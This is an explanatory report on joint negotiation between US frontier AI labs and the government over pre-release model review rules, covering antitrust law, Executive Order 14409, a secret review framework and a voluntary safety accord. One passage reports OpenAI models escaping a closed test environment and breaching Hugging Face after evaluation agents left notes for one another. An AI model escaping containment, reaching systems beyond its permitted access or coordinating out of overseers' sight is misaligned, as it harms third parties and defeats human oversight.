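# Joint negotiation between frontier AI labs and governments over model review rules: competition law and legitimacy

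## What is being negotiated, and which rules of competition law apply?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. They compete for much the same customers. In 2026 they also began to work out with the US government, and to some extent with one another, how outsiders should examine new models before release. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days with certain frontier models before release, and on 29 September six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

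Review rules are the terms of such an examination. They can be loose or strict, but any version has to settle five matters:

- Which models the rules cover. The line can follow the computing power that went into training, a score on tests of dangerous capabilities, or simply a list of companies.
- How long the government has the model before release, which is the review window.
- Who does the evaluating. It may be a government agency or a private auditor. It may even be a rival: in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.
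- What the evaluator may see and keep. Putting questions to a finished model is one level of access, and inspecting its internal parameters or training records is a much deeper one.
- What happens when a model fails. The consequence may be a private warning, an obligation to fix the fault, a delay or a ban.

Each of these costs somebody money, most obviously the window. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation institute METR that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, 60 days is about half the doubling time, so a lab that waits 60 days while its rivals do not will be selling a noticeably older product during that time.

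### Asking, agreeing and holding back

People use "negotiating review rules" for three acts that antitrust law treats very differently. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Three frontier labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, together sell most of the country's chatbot subscriptions. Their executives meet to discuss a 60-day review window.

Suppose the labs leave the meeting with a joint letter asking Congress to require every developer of a covered model to submit it to a federal evaluator 60 days before release. US law gives joint requests for government action broad protection, known as petitioning immunity. Nothing changes in the market unless officials act, and they may refuse, choose 20 days instead, or write a rule that Alder strongly opposes. If Congress does pass the law, each lab waits because it must, and Felstead argues that obeying a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy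 among competitors.

If Congress does nothing, the three labs could sign their own agreement, adopting one definition of a covered model, one outside evaluator, one set of tests and a standard window of 60 days. They would then be agreeing among themselves on common terms, with the competitors deciding instead of the government. How much the agreement restrains competition depends on its terms. A shared test format leaves each lab free to release whenever it likes, but a promise by each lab not to release before day 60 is an output restriction, meaning an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less, or later, than each would alone.

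Finally, the labs keep the promise. Birch finishes a model on 1 March and, acting alone, would release it on 15 March after two weeks of internal testing. Instead, it waits until 30 April, while Alder and Cedar also hold back models. The labs are now carrying out a shared restraint, and Birch's customers get the new model 46 days later.

The three are easy to confuse because the same people discuss the same number in the same room, and one document can do two of these things at once. If the joint letter to Congress adds that its signatories will all observe the 60 days in the meantime, it contains both a request to Congress and an agreement among rivals. A voluntary framework is hard to classify for the same reason. Officials help set the terms, so some of the discussion is addressed to the government. But no statute obliges a lab to follow those terms, and if the labs assure one another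 that they all will, they have an understanding with each other as well as with the White House.

Signing the agreement and delaying a model are also legally separate events. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, under which the agreement alone is enough for a criminal offence. Alder, Birch and Cedar could therefore be criminally liable from the day they sign, even if Cedar abandons the agreement a week later and nobody ever delays a model. The delay matters more to a customer who wants compensation, since customers have to show that the arrangement harmed them.

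### Why an agreement is necessary

The relevant statute is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that this covers only unreasonable restraints, as explained in a guide to the antitrust laws from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Read literally, the ban would cover almost any business deal, since even two people who form a partnership have in some sense stopped competing with each other. Courts worry most about horizontal agreements, which are agreements between competitors.

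King & Spalding's *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals* begins with the point that Section 1 covers only "concerted" activity and leaves a single firm's unilateral conduct to other statutes. So if Cedar decides on its own to give an evaluator 60 days with every new model, it has no Section 1 problem, even if it announces the policy, cites safety as the reason and loses customers over it. Alder is probably safe too if it then copies the policy because it concludes that the public likes it. Felstead cites the Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) as one where the courts declined to treat mere interdependence among a few large rivals, each watching and matching the others, as a violation.

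An agreement does not need to be signed or even written down. A court can infer one from conduct and statements if they show what lawyers call a meeting of minds. The central issue in *Buist v. Anthropic* is how little evidence might be enough. Four consumers filed the class action in the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and that the plaintiffs contend the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

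The plaintiffs say the proposal was an essay of 12 September in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the acceptance was a set of approving public replies from the heads of the other companies. Those replies could as easily be agreement with an opinion as commitment to a plan. It is more awkward for the defendants that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a few days later that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But this does not establish what they were working on, and rivals can cooperate on safety without promising each other to slow down.

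The plaintiffs object only to the agreement between rivals. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety. Nor do they object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

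### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court has to choose a test, and the choice often decides the case.

Some agreements are per se illegal. Once such an agreement is proved, according to an FTC speech on the subject, the court proceeds to judgment without hearing evidence of its actual effects or the business reasons for it. The FTC gives price fixing, bid rigging and market division as the standard examples. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that output restrictions, like price fixing, are ordinarily per se illegal because they are so likely to harm competition. If a judge treated the promise between Alder, Birch and Cedar as a plain output restriction, the labs could not defend it by showing that 60 days of testing had caught a dangerous fault.

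Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. According to the FTC, a court considers the kind of agreement, the harm it might do, and whether the companies reasonably needed it to get the benefits they claim. The three labs would face a long factual argument about how much of the market they hold, whether the evaluator needed 60 days or could have managed with 20, and whether the labs could have had the advantages of a common test without promising each other to wait.

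Under the rule of reason, "benefits" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself might be dangerous. Labs that want to justify a joint delay may therefore have to show that it benefits customers or helps the market work, and Felstead doubts that public safety alone would count.

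The boundary between the two tests is not fixed. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience of, or in an industry where the product could not exist without some rules among competitors. Sport is the usual example, since teams have to agree on the size of the field before they can play. Courts also use an intermediate "quick look" for arrangements that anyone with a basic grasp of economics would recognise as harmful. Labs that agreed a review window among themselves could easily argue that this type of arrangement is new to the courts, but it would be harder to argue that the window is indispensable, since labs have released models for years without one.

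### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department can bring civil cases, and it is the only enforcer that can obtain criminal penalties under federal antitrust law. Violating Section 1 is a felony. The maximum penalty is a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual (FindLaw, *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*). Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations, so an open discussion about safety testing is unlikely to lead to charges. Executives who secretly fixed release dates would be more likely to face them.

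The FTC has only civil powers. It can bring a complaint before its own administrative judge, order a company to stop the conduct, and in some circumstances go directly to federal court. It enforces a separate statute that bans "unfair methods of competition", and private citizens cannot sue under that statute.

State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents and can also enforce their own states' antitrust laws. Even if the Justice Department and the FTC indicated that they did not object to the 60-day window, their view would not bind the attorney general of California or Texas.

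Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. A consumer or business that wins can recover treble damages (three times the actual loss), plus court costs and attorneys' fees. Damages are tripled to give people enough financial reason to take on expensive litigation, according to a US government paper on private enforcement hosted by the FTC. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had ten million subscribers among them, and a jury found that the joint delay cost each subscriber $3, the loss would be $30 million and the award would be $90 million, before fees. Proving the $3 loss would be the hard part, because it requires estimating the value of a model that customers did not yet have.

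The plaintiffs in *Buist* want treble damages and an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct). Felstead thinks this exposure deters labs whatever the result. A general counsel has to consider years of litigation, with class actions and state suits following the first case, and may advise against a safety agreement that a court would eventually have upheld.

### Whether it is lawful and whether it is legitimate

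Joint negotiation raises two separate questions. The first is whether it is lawful, which depends heavily on whether the labs are asking for a rule, agreeing on terms or holding back their products. The second is whether it is legitimate, that is, whether people who did not take part have good reason to accept rules that the regulated companies helped to write.

Whether a joint negotiation is legal and whether it is legitimate are separate questions. The joint letter from Alder, Birch and Cedar could be fully protected by law and still lead to a law that only companies of their size can afford to obey, and a delay that most of the public would welcome could be per se illegal. In the real dispute, the two questions are often raised together. Nick Rowley, the lead attorney in *Buist*, objects to safety under the control of "private self-serving agreements", which is a complaint about who should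 govern AI as much as about the price of a subscription. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' wish for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Their sincerity has little bearing on whether an agreement is per se illegal, but it matters a lot to whether anyone should trust them to help set the length of the review window.

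## What have the labs and the US government agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the labs' dealings with the US government had produced an executive order, an unpublished review framework and a joint statement of commitments. All three are voluntary. The order is public and journalists have quoted from the commitments, but the public knows about the framework only from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

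The nearest precedent dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. These included testing new models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts, and sharing information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments set no review window or penalties, and the companies kept them unevenly.

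### Separate contracts

Government testing of unreleased models began with separate agreements between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They left out other frontier labs and did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the announcement was no longer on the department's website, according to Gold and Holmes's *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

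A lab can sign a contract like this without knowing what its rivals accepted, but under a common framework every lab has a stake in what the others ask for, because the same terms will apply to all of them.

### How 90 days became 30

Gold and Holmes date the administration's change of approach to Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos, a model the company said could exploit security vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. Anthropic gave access only to a controlled group of companies. The White House then drafted an executive order on voluntary review of models before release, and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

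They disagreed about how long the government should have access. The leaked draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have allowed up to 90 days. Two unnamed sources told Gold and Holmes that some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. At METR's four-month doubling time, 90 days is three-quarters of a doubling and 14 days is less than an eighth.

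The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. President Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Accounts of what changed Trump's mind come mostly from Politico's unnamed sources. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it. Sacks reportedly argued to Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and benefit China, and that a voluntary process might later become mandatory. Gizmodo also mentions another explanation, that too few chief executives could attend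 the ceremony. If the first account is right, the heads of two frontier labs helped stop an order that a third lab supported, so the labs were not bargaining as a bloc in May.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The revised order shortens the window from 90 days to 30 and adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafting agencies must consult. The rest of the section on frontier models is almost unchanged.

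Thirty days is much closer to 14 than to 90, but Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the outcome a "minor win" for the technology industry. The government would still set the standard for which models are covered, and companies still feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

### The terms of Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the official text. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process that would work roughly as follows:

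1. The agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
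3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

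The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the definition. The order does not distinguish between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as 30 days before public release. If a lab planned to give a model to hospital and bank security teams on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public launch. Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab that offered the government three days would be within the order's text. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) gives the figure as "at least 30 days", which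 is the reverse of the order's wording.

The order also does not say what happens if a model does badly. It gives the agencies access, but no power to demand a fix or a delay. Section 3 says that nothing in the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, a sentence unchanged from the May draft. The White House made the same point on the day of signing, in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026): "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

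The most important part of the order for joint negotiation may be the president's instruction to agencies to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers", which made the talks that followed official policy. But the order does not mention antitrust law, and it gives the companies no protection for anything they might agree with each other during those talks.

The Congressional Research Service said the arrangement could fall short if major developers declined to take part, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about unreleased models in one place would also attract attackers. Participating labs could expect closer questions about their models' architecture and training data.

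### Compulsion alongside the voluntary process

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, issuing an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, as Méndez reported for Reuters.

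These episodes affect what "voluntary" meant in the talks. No statute required a lab to submit a model for review, but every participating lab had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market for more than two weeks. A lab could reasonably have preferred a predictable 30-day review to the risk of such an order, even if it disliked reviews. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes one person familiar with the discussions as saying that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

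Five Democratic senators raised the same problem in a letter to the administration before the August meeting. They asked what standards it used to judge a model a national security risk, what legal authority it had for the export orders, which agencies made the decisions, and what recourse companies had.

The Financial Times reported on 1 July that the government and the AI companies were in advanced talks on voluntary standards for releasing new models. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad. An announcement might come within a week. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, Méndez noted. Google was also discussing its own forthcoming coding models with the government. The talks on standards were probably about the framework that Executive Order 14409 had called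 for, because the subjects overlap so much, but the reports do not confirm this.

### The August framework

In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to Politico's account, which Gioino relays. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly circulated the draft and that the three companies submitted their edits jointly. This matters for competition law because joint edits would mean that the companies had first agreed on a common position among themselves, while separate edits would show only that each had talked to the government.

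A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete and that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over it with staff from invited companies. SiliconANGLE lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the headline of *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft.

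Accounts differ on what the companies did at the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that those who attended "agreed to the proposed arrangement". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, describes a preview, and Semafor describes a briefing. Nobody has published a signed document or a list of participants, so it is unclear whether each company accepted the terms or only heard them.

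The White House told the firms that it would not publish the framework. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official said the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Critics of different political leanings objected to the secrecy, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text. According to Semafor, officials also told the firms that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

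The table compares the order's published terms with what sources have told reporters about the framework. Most of the right-hand column comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Nolan had a separate source for the missing definitions.

| Matter | Executive Order 14409 (published) | August framework (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
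| How long | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, with models as close to launch as possible |
| Who reviews | The NSA's director determines coverage; the text does not name the testers | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Conditions of access | Confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
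| If a model fails | No provision | Unknown |

The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The day before the meeting, companies wanted to know early whether their models would be covered, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane had publicly hoped for a framework with "defined criteria, timelines". The classified benchmarks may contain a precise threshold, and people at a staff-level briefing would not necessarily have seen them. Even so, a developer without access to the benchmarks cannot tell whether its next model is covered without asking. Axios' sources said companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out altogether. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody has a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

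Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions. The government then tests roughly what the public will get, but the lab has little time to repair a serious fault, and the review does not address the months in which the lab uses the model internally. An incident widely discussed that week involved an unreleased model. Two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment in July and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Nolan writes that OpenAI's researchers traced the episode back to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review in the last 30 days before launch would have come too late to catch that behaviour.

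Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the lab's own employees, but the sentence comes in a passage about secure storage and access logs and could refer to government employees, which only the framework's text would settle. If Nolan is right, this is the most demanding term in the framework, because a lab would lose some use of its best model in its own work for up to a month. It would also extend the review rules to internal use, which many earlier governance proposals did not cover.

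The framework leaves out open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they have been released. Officials told the companies that the framework might cover open-weight models later, according to Mitchell. For now, it does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry the US government, though a voluntary American process would have had little influence over their developers anyway. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. American open-weight developers do not know whether they may submit a model if they want to, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that have been through a government review.

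### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next agreement relied on a different kind of reviewer. On 29 September, after a roundtable with Trump at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the Joint Commitment. It has four parts, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) summarises as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball gives some of the detail:

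- Each company adopts controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models, alignment being the extent to which a model does what its developers intend.
- Each company gives its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into technical systems.
- A third party assesses the company, under requirements that Duball calls broad.
- An independent committee at board level reviews internal progress reports on the controls.

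None of the four, as reported, gives the government access to a model or delays a release. The executive order and the August framework covered officials examining a particular model for a few weeks, while the Joint Commitment covers how a company supervises itself year-round, with an auditor it hires. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the commitment replaced the framework, so a lab may be dealing with both.

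Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to the September coverage linked from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Both had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's absence is more surprising because it had signed a testing agreement with the Commerce Department in May and took part in the August meeting. Nvidia signed, although it is best known for its chips and the models it develops are largely open-weight. The August framework, as reported, does not cover open-weight models.

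The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but, as Duball points out, not the FTC, which would ordinarily pursue a company for misleading consumers about its safety practices. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes the accord as voluntary. A signatory that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly government, but no penalty under the accord itself.

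Zuckerberg told reporters that the pact "is a start", and Amodei said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Duball calls the pact a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump still opposed and on which Congress was deadlocked.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the developers were "moving together as one", an awkward phrase for competitors. Six rivals signing one document do look more like parties to a horizontal agreement than NIST's separate contractors did. But their reported promises concern each company's internal supervision. They did not promise each other to hold back models, which is what the plaintiffs in *Buist* had complained of eleven days earlier.

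### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department that works on AI safety, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence. It also makes the gap in the August framework more significant, because the White House has more room to influence reviews if they fall to various officials with no single agency in charge.

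On 3 December the six signatories met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on deadlines. Semafor first reported the agreement, citing an administration official, and described it as nonbinding (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House published the commitments on X that evening. Stan lists them as follows.

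| What each company committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance | 31 January 2027 |

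An outsider could confirm most of these steps, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, at least if the company cooperates. The steps are also mostly preparatory. Stan points out that there is a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for finishing their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the one for minimum standards, so an auditor who started work in early January might find that the company had not yet settled the standards for its controls.

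Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs and attended the meeting where six competitors agreed on a common timetable. His presence makes an FTC challenge to that timetable seem less likely, though other enforcers and private plaintiffs could still bring one.

As of 6 December 2026 the pledges remained voluntary and the first deadline was still more than three weeks away.

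## Why would rival labs want to settle review terms together, and what divides them?

A long review sets a lab back much less when its rivals have to wait too. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued more generally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push AI companies to underinvest in safety. Responsible development may therefore depend, they argued, on the companies solving a collective action problem, in which each one's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off.

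### The review-window game

Suppose Alder and Birch, two of the invented labs from the earlier example, are each deciding whether to give the government 30 or 60 days with their next model before release. Neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers below represent everything a lab cares about, including sales, reputation and its own wish to avoid a disaster. Higher is better, and Alder's number comes first.

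| | Birch grants 60 days | Birch grants 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alder grants 60 days | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Alder grants 30 days | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If Birch grants 60 days, Alder gets 6 by doing the same and 8 by granting 30, because Alder then reaches customers a month earlier. If Birch grants 30 days, Alder gets 1 by granting 60 and 4 by granting 30. Alder therefore does better with 30 days whatever Birch does, and the same holds for Birch. Both grant 30 days and get 4 each, although they could have had 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless, since both would rather have 60 days apply to both labs than 30.

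If the two chief executives merely promise each other 60 days, the payoffs don't change. When Birch keeps its word, Alder still gets 6 by keeping its own and 8 by cheating. An agreement helps if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a lab that promises 60 days and grants 30 loses 2.5 points, either under the contract or through public embarrassment. If Birch keeps its word, Alder now gets 5.5 by cheating, which is less than 6. But if Birch cheats, Alder gets 1.5 by cheating too and only 1 by keeping its word, so Alder should keep its promise only if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to do the same. With a penalty above 3 points, 60 days is the better choice for Alder whatever Birch does.

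Repeated dealings can deter cheating as a penalty would. Alder could grant 60 days for as long as Birch does, and go back to 30 permanently if Birch ever cheats. By cheating, Birch would get 8 once and 4 on every later release, instead of 6 each time. Birch does at least as well by keeping to 60 days if it values each release at least half as much as the one before. A lab that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead might not value later releases that much, so cooperation is harder to sustain when the labs think a great deal depends on a single model.

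A government minimum is simpler. If the law requires at least 60 days and the government enforces it, neither lab can choose 30, and both get 6. Alder does not have to trust Birch or even talk to it. But officials have to pick the number, and if they chose 120 days, both labs could end up with less than 4. The law also binds only the companies it can reach, so a foreign lab that allows no review would be in the position of the lab that gets 8.

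Askell and her co-authors listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four of them would change numbers in the table: a larger benefit when everyone cooperates (the 6), a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 1), a smaller gain from taking advantage of others (the 8) and a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 4). The fifth is trust, which does not help in the original table because a company does better by granting 30 days even if its partner is certain to grant 60. Once there is a penalty of 2.5, the company's best choice depends on whether it trusts its partner to grant 60.

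Events can also change how much labs value each outcome. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused its own model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If labs came to value short reviews by both sides at less than 1, each would grant 60 days even when it expected its rival to grant 30, though each would still prefer that only its rival grant 60.

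### The same table describes a cartel

Two cement makers could face the same payoffs. If both charge a high price they get 6 each, and if both charge a low price they get 4 each. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the customers and gets 8, while the other gets 1. So both cut their prices, and builders get cheap cement. Competition law is meant to protect that result, which is bad only for the sellers. The cement makers could escape it as the labs could, through an enforceable agreement or a minimum price set by the government.

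The labs' payoffs alone therefore cannot show whether a joint review window is a safety measure or collusion, because those payoffs can be identical in both cases while the effect on the public differs. Suppose the public loses 5 points because the extra 30 days delay a useful product. In one case, the extra month gives reviewers a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would do 100 points of damage. The expected benefit is 10 points, so the public gains 5 overall. In another case, reviewers find everything they are going to find by day 30, and the second month only lets both labs sell their old models for longer, so the public loses 5 points overall.

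Executives who honestly believe they are in the first case may be in the second, so their sincerity does not settle which case applies. A record of what reviewers found between day 31 and day 60, and how serious it was, would be more useful. Outsiders are unlikely to get that record while the review framework is secret.

### Bargaining with the government as a group

Negotiating together also gives the labs more leverage with officials, because a voluntary framework achieves little if the main developers stay out of it. The government can go ahead without one lab out of five, but it has nothing to review if all five refuse. The group can use the threat of a joint refusal to ask for a shorter review window or stricter confidentiality.

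Labs that negotiate together can also offer more than they could separately. Alder cannot risk granting 60 days alone, but it might accept 60 if Birch is bound by the same terms. Joint bargaining could therefore lengthen or shorten the review window, and observers who see only the final number cannot easily tell which happened.

If every lab has to agree, the group can offer no longer a review window than its least willing member will accept. If five labs would accept at most 60, 60, 45, 30 and 14 days, their joint offer is 14. The other four could go ahead without the least willing lab, but it would then release its models weeks before theirs and take their customers. They could offer it something else it wants, or ask the government to impose a longer window on everyone. A lab that wants long reviews may prefer a law because it does not need the consent of the most reluctant rival.

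Meta currently looks like the least willing member. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers and found that Meta rejects the premise of review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. He proposes giving the government technical staff and partly trained models while training is still under way. The Joint Commitment, which Meta signed, contains no review window. That omission could mean that the most reluctant company set the terms, but President Trump's dislike of mandatory rules would explain it just as well.

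### The export controls as leverage

The June export-control order against Anthropic was the government's strongest demonstration of its power over a lab. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring the company to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The law firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them.

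Anthropic described the order as suspending access for non-US nationals, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The company presumably shut out everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The government had not published the order, so outsiders could not check the reasoning behind it.

The controls lasted 18 days, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach unauthorized people, in the announcement that ended the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,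 called the result a "fragile truce".

The 18-day shutdown was shorter than the 30-day review window in the executive order, but the two are hard to compare because a review postpones income that a lab has not started to earn, while a shutdown takes a working product away from customers who may have built their own services on it. If a lab thinks a day of shutdown costs five times as much as a day of delayed release, the 18 days cost as much as 90 days of review. It would then accept a 30-day review if doing so cut the chance of a similar shutdown by more than 33 percentage points.

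The controls were also aimed at one company. While Anthropic's models were offline, its rivals could keep selling theirs, though OpenAI had to hold back the full launch of GPT-5.6. Common rules offer each lab some protection against being singled out. It would be much harder for the government to switch off every leading model at once, because Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

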